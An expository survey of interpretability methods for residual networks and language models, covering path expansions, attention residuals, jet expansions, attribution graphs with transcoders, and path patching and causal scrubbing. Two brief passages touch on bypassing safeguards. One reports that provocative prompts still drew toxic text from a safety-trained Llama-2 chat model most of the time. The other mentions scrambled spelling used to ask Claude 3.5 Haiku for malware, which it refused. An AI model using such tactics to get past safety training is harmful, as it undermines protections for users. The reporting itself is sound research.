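Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks to imitate a much deeper one with 128 blocks. When every block of the deep network had its own random weights, the small networks could not follow it step by step, and their loss fell as 1/depth. The small networks' changes to the stream also resembled those in the language models. Averaging can therefore produce the observed pattern, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might too.

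They allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers share a function and later groups use the results of earlier ones. In one test, they gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one stream vector at a time from the normal run. Two separate groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that seems to collect what the model knows about the Space Needle and a later one that seems to extract the city.

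If this picture is right, the prediction needs a path through at least one layer from each group. Adding layers would enlarge the groups and create many more paths of about the same useful length. That would explain why researchers find multi-step mechanisms in language models even though each extra layer helps only a little. But one prompt is only an illustration, and it does not show how many such groups a model has.

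### Learning the weights of the paths

As the residual stream grows with depth, each layer's share of it shrinks. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the Kimi Team, which develops the Kimi language models, calls this dilution. The team's remedy, attention residuals, gives each block a learned mixture of the earlier outputs instead of their sum.

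*Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula. If v₀ is the embedding and vᵢ the output of block i, then block l reads

Σ αₗᵢ vᵢ, with αₗᵢ proportional to exp(qₗ · norm(vᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the embedding and all earlier blocks, and the weights αₗᵢ add up to 1. The vector qₗ is fixed after training, but the weights still vary from token to token because the outputs vᵢ do. The mechanism works like an attention head that looks back over layers at a single position.

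Each path now has a weight of its own. Take two blocks, and suppose that the final layer reads a mixture too. Let the second block give 0.3 to the embedding and 0.7 to the first block, and let the final layer give 0.2 to the embedding, 0.3 to the first block and 0.5 to the second:

| Path | Weight |
|---|---|
| Skip both blocks | 0.2 |
| First block only | 0.3 |
| Second block only | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
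| First block, then second | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

The path weights add up to 1 for any number of blocks, because the weights in each mixture add up to 1. In an ordinary residual network, each of the 2ⁿ paths has a weight of 1. With mixtures, if every block read only the block just before it, all the weight would be on the single path through all the blocks, as in a plain network. If every block read only the embedding, no path would be longer than one block. Training can produce any weighting between these extremes.

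The output is an exact sum of path terms only when the blocks are linear and the mixtures are frozen. Even then, a path's contribution also depends on how much its blocks stretch the vector.

The mixture weights are enough to calculate the average path length. For paths that end at a block, it is 1 plus the weighted average of the path lengths for the sources that block reads. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) follows the Kimi Team in starting every vector qₗ at zero, which makes every mixture an even average. With 54 blocks, the average path length is then about 3.6, the same as De and Smith's account of normalization gives for an ordinary residual network before training. Attention residuals therefore start with the same weighting toward short paths, but training can change it directly.

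It is less clear how selective the mixtures become. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers of a 28-layer model and calls this nearly uniform, though an even split over 28 sources would give each less than 0.04. It also describes the original method as reading the running sums after each layer, which grow more alike with depth. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Depth Memory* describe the method as reading the separate outputs, so the low weights may not apply to the method as the Kimi Team defined it. The variant proposed in *Delta Attention Residuals* reads separate outputs, and its largest weight reached about 0.6.

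Keeping every earlier output also takes a lot of memory, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. A version that uses less memory adds up the outputs within each group of consecutive layers and learns weights only for the group totals and the unfinished current group. The large language model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses groups of four transformer layers. Once a group is complete, later blocks must give all its outputs the same weight, so they can no longer weight paths differently based on the layer where they leave the group.

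Luo and colleagues compared attention residuals with an ordinary stream and with hyper-connections. They also tested a version with several queries, which lets different parts of the stream vector use different mixtures. The table shows the loss on held-out text, with one training run for each entry.

| Parameters | Ordinary stream | Hyper-connections | Attention residuals | With several queries |
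|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.999 | 2.970 | 2.969 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.931 | 2.876 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.807 | 2.759 | 2.754 |

On a second dataset, of web text, the single-query version did better than the ordinary stream at 100 million parameters but worse at 1 billion. Luo and colleagues attribute the worse result to the single query, which forces the whole vector to use one mixture. Those runs also started from random queries instead of zeros, which might explain part of the reversal.

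A lower loss shows that learned weights can be better than equal ones, but it doesn't show that the models use longer paths. The gain could come from giving useful early outputs more weight, which might shorten the average path. Calculating the average path length from a trained model's mixtures would be a quick first check, and rerunning the model without paths above a given length would show whether its performance depends on them.

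## Expanding real language models: freezing, approximating or replacing the nonlinear parts

Path sums are exact for attention-only transformers with frozen attention patterns, but the language models people use also contain MLPs and layer normalization. Three nonlinear steps prevent a direct expansion of these models: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the division by the standard deviation in layer normalization, and the activation function in each MLP neuron.

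Freezing works fairly well for softmax and normalization, because their results multiply other parts of the computation. One can also freeze MLP neurons, like the ReLU gates earlier, but a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so the path terms would be exact but hard to interpret. Researchers have tried three other approaches: taking derivatives of the whole model at one input, expanding its blocks as polynomials, and training a more readable substitute for the MLPs.

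### Derivatives at one input

The Jacobian of a full transformer is also an exact sum over paths. Grouping the paths by the kinds of block they pass through leaves only four totals to examine: bypass, attention-only, MLP-only and mixed.

This approach differentiates the softmax instead of freezing it. If P is a head's attention pattern and V stands for the vectors it copies, the head's output is PV, and a small change to the input changes it by

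(δP)V + P(δV).

Freezing the attention patterns keeps only the second term. The Jacobian also keeps the first, so it includes the effect of an earlier head on where a later head attends, at least for small changes.

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, a single-author preprint, computes the four totals for small changes made partway through a network. It measures whether they reinforce or cancel one another with the ratio

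R = (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄)² / (t₁² + t₂² + t₃² + t₄²),

where each t is one group's effect on the output. R is 4 if all four effects are equal, 0 if they cancel completely, and 1 on average if their signs are random.

In the image transformer ViT-B/16, the ratio R was 0.284 for a direction obtained by changing the background texture in photographs of birds. Random directions gave 0.277, so the cancellation seems to come from the network's paths in general rather than from anything specific to backgrounds. Swin-T, another image transformer, had a ratio of 1.113, so the cancellation is not a general property of transformers.

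R equals 1 plus a term for each pair of groups. The term is negative when the two groups push the output in opposite directions. In ViT-B/16 and both language models, the term's average was clearly negative for two of the six pairs. For the language models, the direction encoded whether two named entities share an attribute.

| Pair of groups | ViT-B/16 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
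| Attention-only and mixed | −0.157 | −0.262 | −0.332 |
| Bypass and MLP-only | −0.061 | −0.213 | −0.108 |

Paths that go through an MLP tend to push the output in the opposite direction from attention-only paths, so an analysis of attention alone would overestimate some effects.

The amount of cancellation depends on how the paths are grouped. Regrouping the same derivative in ViT-B/16 by early and late blocks raised R from 0.284 to 0.409. In the language models, the four groups showed little more cancellation for the attribute direction than for random directions, with a difference in R of −0.03 in Qwen2.5 and −0.05 in Llama-3.2. Separating a selected set of neurons in the last MLP from the rest widened the difference to −0.11 and −0.17, because neurons with opposite effects had been in the same group. A group's small total may therefore be the sum of large terms that cancel.

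ResNet-18 is an exception to the dominance of short paths. With only two blocks left before the output, the path through both carried 90.6% of the gradient energy. One of the two is a downsampling block, and deletion experiments had already shown that downsampling blocks are unusually important, so this doesn't contradict the results for 54 blocks.

The derivatives predicted the effects of small changes well. In ViT-B/16, they gave the right sign for the change in the output 99.99% of the time. But they have to be recomputed for every input. In Qwen2.5, changing only the form of the prompt moved the average effect of the same edit on the choice between two answers from +0.0065 to −0.0018 logits.

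### Polynomials in place of blocks

Chen and colleagues look for terms that are functions of the input, so that researchers can study a path without first running the model on a text. Their jet expansions use Taylor polynomials, as the Residual Expansion Theorem does. But the theorem expands every block around the same vector and needs a small residual scale, whereas a jet expansion uses several vectors, called centers, and works at any scale.

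Consider a second block f₂ that receives x + f₁(x). Taking each of the two parts as a center gives

f₂(x + f₁(x)) = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + remainder.

T₁ is the Taylor polynomial of f₂ around x and belongs to the path through f₂ alone. T₂ is its Taylor polynomial around f₁(x) and belongs to the path through both blocks. Both are evaluated at the vector that f₂ actually receives. The weights w₁ and w₂ are nonnegative and sum to 1.

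For example, let f₁(x) = −2x, f₂(x) = x² and the input be 1. The second block receives −1 and outputs 1. The centers are 1 and −2, and with equal weights the expansion gives:

| Degree of the polynomials | T₁ | T₂ | Weighted sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At degree 0, the polynomials are the constants f₂(x) and f₂(f₁(x)). These are the composed functions from the incorrect sum over paths, so the jet expansion corrects that sum by adding weights and an error term.

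Applying the same step to every block and to the final normalization gives up to 2ᴸ terms for L blocks, plus a remainder. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues expand around only a few chosen centers.

Raising the degree does not always shrink the remainder. The error depends on how far the centers are from the vector the block receives, and that distance is set by the network, not by the degree. If the distance is too large, a higher degree can make the approximation worse. For example, the Taylor polynomials of 1/x around 1, of degree 0 to 4, give 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11 at x = 3, moving further from the correct value of 1/3 each time. Layer normalization involves a division, so it can have this problem.

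For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe the method as a way to rewrite a network rather than approximate it. The remainder is by definition whatever the other terms leave out, so the equation holds for any centers, weights and degree. Its exactness is therefore no evidence that the terms describe the network well.

The choice of weights is a more serious problem for interpreting single paths. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing weights that make the remainder small for a given input. In the example, this puts all the weight on the path through f₂ alone at degree 0 and on the path through both blocks at degree 1. At degree 2, each polynomial equals the block's whole output, so a path's term is its weight, and any weights fit perfectly. A more accurate polynomial therefore doesn't lead to a better division among the paths. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that expansions are not unique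 and recommend treating the degree and weights as settings to tune.

### The logit lens

The simplest jet expansion is the logit lens, a tool researchers were already using. It takes the stream vector after some block, applies the final normalization and the unembedding as if no blocks were left, and reads off the most likely tokens. This is an expansion of the final step with one center, the intermediate stream vector, and a polynomial of degree 0. Everything the later blocks add to the stream goes into the remainder.

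The logit lens often fails on the GPT-Neo models. Chen and colleagues found that higher-degree polynomials gave more meaningful tokens for GPT-Neo 2.7B, perhaps because they include indirect effects of early layers. But their formula evaluates the polynomial at the final stream vector, which already contains everything the later blocks added. More meaningful tokens therefore don't show that the intermediate vector held the answer.

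They also tried a version with one center for each block's output, which divides a prediction among the blocks. For several GPT models, they compared the logits from both versions with the real ones on 100 sentences. The average cosine similarities were high and often close to 1, though they varied between models. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because cosine similarity ignores size and can be high just because both sets of logits contain the same large constant, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

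### Extracting n-grams without any text

A path that avoids attention depends only on the current token, so one can evaluate it for every token in the vocabulary and list the next tokens it favors, without running the model on any text. Chen and colleagues did this for the direct path and for paths through a single MLP, and got tables of bigrams. Adding an attention head to the path gave three-token patterns like the skip-trigrams of attention-only models. They left out positional information.

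Some components had recognizable roles. In OLMo-7B, the path through the third MLP promotes the suffix "-ing", and one head in the first layer promotes phrases such as "for … purposes". Removing the components to test these roles lowered the logits of the tokens concerned in every case. For one MLP in Llama-2-7B, the logit of "-ing" fell by 9.69. For four attention heads in OLMo-7B, however, the drops ranged from 0.0001 to 0.157, which is too small to be much evidence of a role. Removing a component removes every path through it, so even a large drop doesn't show that the bigram path caused it.

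They then followed the bigrams through the training of OLMo-7B. Early in training, the top entries were nonsense such as "ICUirling". Sensible pairs such as "at least" appeared later, and the top ten settled around step 200,000 of 555,000. The model kept acquiring the bigrams of its final version long after the loss had nearly stopped falling. This is partly to be expected, because any slowly changing part of a model approaches its final state by the end of training.

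Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training hid the toxic knowledge in Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of removing it. This model is a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers trained with human feedback, which is widely thought to make a model less toxic. On the ToxiGen test, the toxicity score fell from 21.25 to 0. But the total probability of bigrams from a list of toxic keywords fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377, or about 2%. With strongly provocative prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original.

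The results with provocative prompts support this conclusion on their own. The bigrams add less evidence because they come from paths that leave out attention. If the training changed how the model uses context, the bigrams would hardly change, whether or not the model still had the knowledge.

### Replacing the MLPs with sparse features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a substitute for the MLPs instead of expanding them. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input with units called features. A feature stays at zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training penalizes having many features active at once, which tends to make each feature respond to something a person can recognize, such as the word "digital".

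In a per-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes only to that layer's MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature also reads at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

They trained such substitutes for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest substitute for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and its error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its error was about 21.7%.

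With all its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The cases were moderately hard, limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors in one layer also affect the next, so they can build up.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make three changes:

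1. They freeze the attention patterns at their values on that prompt.
2. They freeze the divisors in layer normalization.
3. They add back, as a constant, whatever part of each MLP's output the features fail to reproduce.

The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on the prompt. As with the remainder in a jet expansion, the correction guarantees this match.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the logits of likely next tokens. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Two features are connected only through skip connections and frozen attention heads, so the edge between them is an exact sum over all the linear paths that connect them. The edges into a feature add up to its input, and the only nonlinearity left is the threshold each feature applies to that input.

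For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, a path starts at each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". It goes through features for the word, then through features that promote its first letter, and ends at the logit for "DAG".

### Adding up influence over all paths

An attribution graph can have millions of edges and far more paths. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output over all paths at once. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide each weight by the total for all edges entering the same node, so the weights entering each node add up to 1. These shares form a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

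The entries of A² are the total strengths of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, those of A³ cover three-edge paths, and so on. The influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The inverse gives the sum over all paths because edges only lead forward through the network. If no path has more than m edges, all powers above Aᵐ are zero. Multiplying (I − A) by (I + A + … + Aᵐ) then leaves only I, so the second factor is the inverse of the first, and one matrix inversion replaces listing every path.

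Here is a small made-up graph with one token, two features F and G, an error node and one logit:

| Node | Incoming edges | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| F | 2 from the token | 1 |
| G | 3 from F, −1 from the error node | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Logit | 2 from F, −2 from G | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The token reaches the logit through F alone with a strength of 0.5, and through F and then G with a strength of 1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Its influence is therefore 0.875. The error node supplies the other 0.125.

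Influence measures how involved a node is, not how the output would change without it. F has an influence of 0.875, but deleting it would leave the logit at 0, because G's input would fall to −1, below its threshold, and G would switch off. F adds 2 to the logit directly and subtracts 3 through G. Influence doesn't show this cancellation because it uses absolute values. Adding up the signed paths does, but it wrongly predicts that deleting F would raise the logit by 1, because it doesn't account for G's threshold.

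Ameisen and colleagues use influence to prune their graphs. They rank the nodes, keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the influence on the logits, and then keep the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They also calculate a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph and not from errors or pruned nodes. For one prompt with an acronym, different thresholds gave these results:

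| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Shorter paths by design

The same powers of A give the average path length from the tokens to the logits. On one prompt, it was 2.3 edges with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, features in the first layer replaced them all.

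Such chains occur partly because the stream vector grows through the network in many models, so these models have to keep amplifying a piece of information for later layers to use it. A single cross-layer feature can represent all of these amplification steps.

The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may misrepresent the model. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the real model works this way. The figure of 2.3 is not evidence that language models rely on short paths, because the designers chose a substitute that shortens them.

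Errors also accumulate less over short paths. For another prompt, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoder graphs had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but the share of influence that could be traced back to the tokens was 0.61 for cross-layer and 0.37 for per-layer. If each step loses about a fifth of the influence, paths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps keep about 60% and 40%, close to the measured shares. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

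### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one. They are especially common on unusual text. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention patterns leaves a different gap, because the graph then doesn't explain why heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens just after that letter in the question. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected where the heads attended. Induction heads raise the same problem, and Ameisen and colleagues say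 that this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names switch the declining features off. So a graph of active features cannot show why the model answered a question it should have declined.

One could avoid making a new graph for each prompt by using the fixed weights between features, which don't depend on the input. But millions of features share one stream, so many of these weights are accidental, like the large but useless entry for "utions" in the one-layer model. Many of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. The weights made more sense when Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on two-digit additions. Features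 for inputs ending in 6 and 9 then fed into features for sums ending in 5, as expected.

Training the substitute also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Others can avoid some of this training by using existing transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for making attribution graphs of open models. It also lets users set features to chosen values and observe the effect on the output. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

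A substitute can reproduce the original MLPs' outputs but compute them differently. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the 18-layer model and its adjusted version. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Long paths in an attribution graph are therefore less reliable than single edges.

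## Testing a path by changing what flows along it

Path patching tests paths in the model itself, whereas attribution graphs show which paths matter in a simplified copy of it. Researchers run the model on two inputs, let the second input affect the output only along chosen paths, and measure how much the output changes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths.

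### Two inputs and a tree

Take a small transformer with two heads, A and B, in one layer, followed by an MLP, M. As in the earlier two-block tree, each path has its own copy of the input:

x₀ + A(x₁) + B(x₂) + M(x₃ + A(x₄) + B(x₅)).

To patch the path through A and then M, one gives x₄ the second text and the other five copies the first.

Suppose the stream at the last position is a single number. The last token is the same in both texts and has an embedding of 0. Each head adds 2 on the first text and 0 on the second. M returns its input clipped to the range 0 to 2.

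| Paths that receive the second text | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 2 + M(4) = 6 | 0 |
| A, skipping M | 0 + 2 + M(4) = 4 | −2 |
| A, then M | 2 + 2 + M(2) = 6 | 0 |
| B, then M | 2 + 2 + M(2) = 6 | 0 |
| A then M, and B then M | 2 + 2 + M(0) = 4 | −2 |
| Both paths through A | 0 + 2 + M(2) = 4 | −2 |
| All paths through A or B | 0 + 0 + M(0) = 0 | −6 |

Changing only one of the two paths that run through a head and then M has no effect, but changing both lowers the output by 2. Either head alone is enough to keep M at its maximum, so someone who tested only one path at a time would wrongly conclude that M does not depend on the heads.

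### Components, edges and paths

Patching a component, also called activation patching, replaces its output everywhere, as in the row for both paths through A. Patching an edge replaces only what one component passes directly to another, such as A's part of M's input. In this small model only one path uses that edge, so patching the edge is the same as patching the path.

In a deeper network, many paths share each edge. The 54-block image network has 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths but only 1,540 edges, including those from the input and to the output. The edge from block 10 to block 20 lies on 2⁴³ paths, or about 9 trillion, because a path can go through or skip each of the 9 blocks before block 10 and the 34 after block 20.

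Searching over edges therefore avoids having to test exponentially many paths. ACDC, a widely used automated method, goes through a model's edges and removes those that can be patched with little change to the output. The remaining edges form a circuit, but a list of edges isn't enough to tell which paths matter. If a circuit has edges from A and B to M, and from M to two later heads C and D, it contains four paths through M. If C uses only the information from A, and D uses only the information from B, then only two of those paths matter.

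Even one run per component and input can be too slow, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating each component's effect as the change in its output multiplied by the gradient. This method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

The estimate fails where the response is not linear. In the example, M is flat around its input of 4, so attribution patching would predict no effect from patching both paths into M, although the real effect is −2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) notes that there is still no general account of when the method is numerically reliable. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors with parentheses, tried attribution patching on edges but did not get circuits that reproduced the model's behavior reasonably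 well, and went back to patching heads one by one.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured performance by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56. The second input was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

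To test whether one head directly affects a receiver, such as the logits or the query of a later head, they did the following:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the heads' outputs.
2. Run it on the original sentence with the chosen head's output taken from the second sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but recompute the MLPs. Save what reaches the receiver.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, give the receiver the saved value, and recompute everything after it. Measure the logit difference.

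This blocks every route through another head but allows routes through MLPs. A head in the tenth layer has three MLPs after it, so its "direct" effect on the logits covers eight paths.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards:

- Name-mover heads attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy it.
- Other heads change the name movers' queries, so that they attend less to "John".
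- Those heads in turn rely on duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which detect that "John" has appeared before.
- Previous-token heads supply the keys that the induction heads need.

An expansion with frozen attention patterns would miss the second step, because it works through queries.

The full circuit has 26 heads. With all other heads replaced by their average outputs, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the intact model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and the circuit includes eight of these backup heads. Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lower the logit of the right name. *APP* (2025) warns that automated searches may leave out components with such negative effects.

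A circuit can match the model's performance and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues' full circuit came within 0.46 of the model's normal performance, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should have similar effects if the circuit contains everything relevant. The results were similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

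### Joint effects

The backup heads are a real case of the redundancy in the small example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed the eleven name movers and backup heads one at a time, and the drops in the logit difference added up to 0.67. Removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the individual effects.

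*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the joint effect of patching several components is the sum of their separate effects plus interaction terms, which resemble the interaction coefficients for blocks. Many studies choose a circuit by scoring components one at a time, but these scores may not predict the effect of patching the components together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead scores each set of heads by intervening on all of them at once.

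Separate effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. On this account, an induction head takes its values and queries straight from the embeddings and its keys from the previous-token head. They fed a second text through all the other paths into the induction heads, which should make no difference if the account is right.

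The account's score is based on the average absolute change in the loss on each token. A score of 100% means the loss didn't change on any token, and 0% means it changed as much as it does when every path through the induction heads is fed the second text.

| Part of the account tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% |
| Queries | 48.7% |
| Keys | 53.3% |
| All three together | 28.2% |

The separate scores fall short of 100% by a total of 133.9 points, but the joint score falls short by 71.8. The absolute values may explain part of this difference, because two changes that push the loss in opposite directions partly cancel when made together.

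The score rose to 73.5% after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed more paths, including some from other first-layer heads and some that let the induction heads match up to three tokens instead of one. The need for longer matches agrees with Elhage and colleagues' corrected diagram. One of the two induction heads also seemed to favor words that are likely to repeat, whatever came before them. The simple account describes a real mechanism but only part of what these heads do.

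### The choice of second input

The importance of a path depends on the replacement as well as the model. In the small example, patching the path through A and then M has no effect if A's replacement output is 0. But if a different text makes A output −2, M receives 0 instead of 4 and the output falls by 2.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model completes with a number 88.1% of the time. They changed what two heads received, either by adding noise to the number in the prompt or by using a different number:

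| Head | Noisy number | Different number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |

They suggest that these heads help the model recognize that the prompt contains a number. Swapping in a different number preserves this information, so the heads appear unimportant. Both results are valid, but only swapping in a different number isolates the effect of the number's value.

Researchers can also choose the second input to produce a particular error. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how the model completes a range of years with a later year. In the second input, the starting year ends in 01, so a component that normally favors years after the starting year favors almost every year. The paper uses this to test paths such as the one from an attention layer through a particular MLP to the logits.

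*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) relies less on a single replacement value by checking whether a circuit still works for every value the other components can take over a continuous range of inputs. This is a much stronger test than replacing those components' values with zeros or averages, but its guarantee covers only the chosen range.

### Causal scrubbing

Path patching can test which paths matter without any claim about what information they carry. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests explanations that also state what each important part of a model computes.

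Suppose that, according to an explanation, a head only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. We should then be able to replace the head's output on (5, 6, 7) with its output on (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers are greater than 3. Parts that are unimportant under the explanation can receive any input. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, working back from the output, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

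Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. A partial explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance, and a more detailed one recovered 72%. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a score of zero is set at the model's loss on randomly shuffled labels. That loss is very high for such a confident model, so a model that gave every sequence the same probability would have scored above 72%.

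The group also tested induction heads in what appears to be the same model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the standard account recovered 35% of the heads' contribution to the average loss on text selected to make induction useful. That share rose to 86% as the researchers revised the account.

A false explanation can also pass the test. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* shows that replacements may improve a model's answers on some inputs and worsen them on others, leaving the average loss unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this cancellation by measuring the absolute change on each input. Different calculations can also give the same result. For positive numbers, a model that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y passes as one that checks whether x is greater than y, unless the explanation also specifies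 the intermediate steps.

A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing later wrote that they were confused about what its scores mean. They stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores. They now recommend judging such methods by whether they help with a practical task.

### Different circuits for the same behavior

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a discovered circuit is the only one that explains a behavior. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the text, but the circuits came from sets of tokens that differed in how often they appeared in the training data.

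The circuits had different edges, yet a circuit found with one set of tokens generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, a core of shared edges was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of tokens gave different circuits. Redundancy can explain this. If either of two routes is enough, a search that removes edges one by one may keep either. So when a circuit lacks a path, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that path.

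To check their tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules that relied on different components, and the tests did detect the difference. Their main result covers only copying, with a smaller replication on grammatical agreement. They did not look for differences at the level of token positions or features inside a component.

They found a serious problem with a common way of evaluating circuits, which keeps all the outgoing edges of every chosen component. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with this method than when they kept only the edges the search had selected. A claim about edges or paths needs the stricter test, because the looser one lets information through on routes that the explanation leaves out.

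### From importance to function

If patching a path changes the output, the path matters for the inputs and replacement values tested. If patching every path outside a chosen set leaves the output unchanged, that set is sufficient, but the model may still use other paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that vote on an answer, where any majority passes this second test even though all of them vote. Neither result shows what a path computes, and both may fail to hold for other kinds of text.

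Changing one property of the second input at a time can show what a path carries. Wang and colleagues did this for the heads that steer the name movers away from "John". These heads pass on both the name itself and the position where it first appeared, but position matters more. With a random name but the original position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original name but the two names' positions swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit.

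Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict when the model would make errors. If the model avoids names that have appeared twice, repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should lead to more errors. When they added a sentence about Mary, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on these inputs.

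## When a sum of paths explains and when it restates the computation

An exact sum over paths holds for any weights, including random ones. If we replace the trained weights of a one-layer attention-only transformer with random numbers and freeze its attention patterns, its 13 path terms still add up exactly to its logits, although the model has learned nothing. Evidence about what a network learned therefore has to come from the terms themselves, not from the exactness of their sum. For example, Elhage and colleagues compared the OV tables of trained heads with those of randomly initialized ones. The random tables had about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, while the tables of many trained heads had mostly positive ones, a sign of copying.

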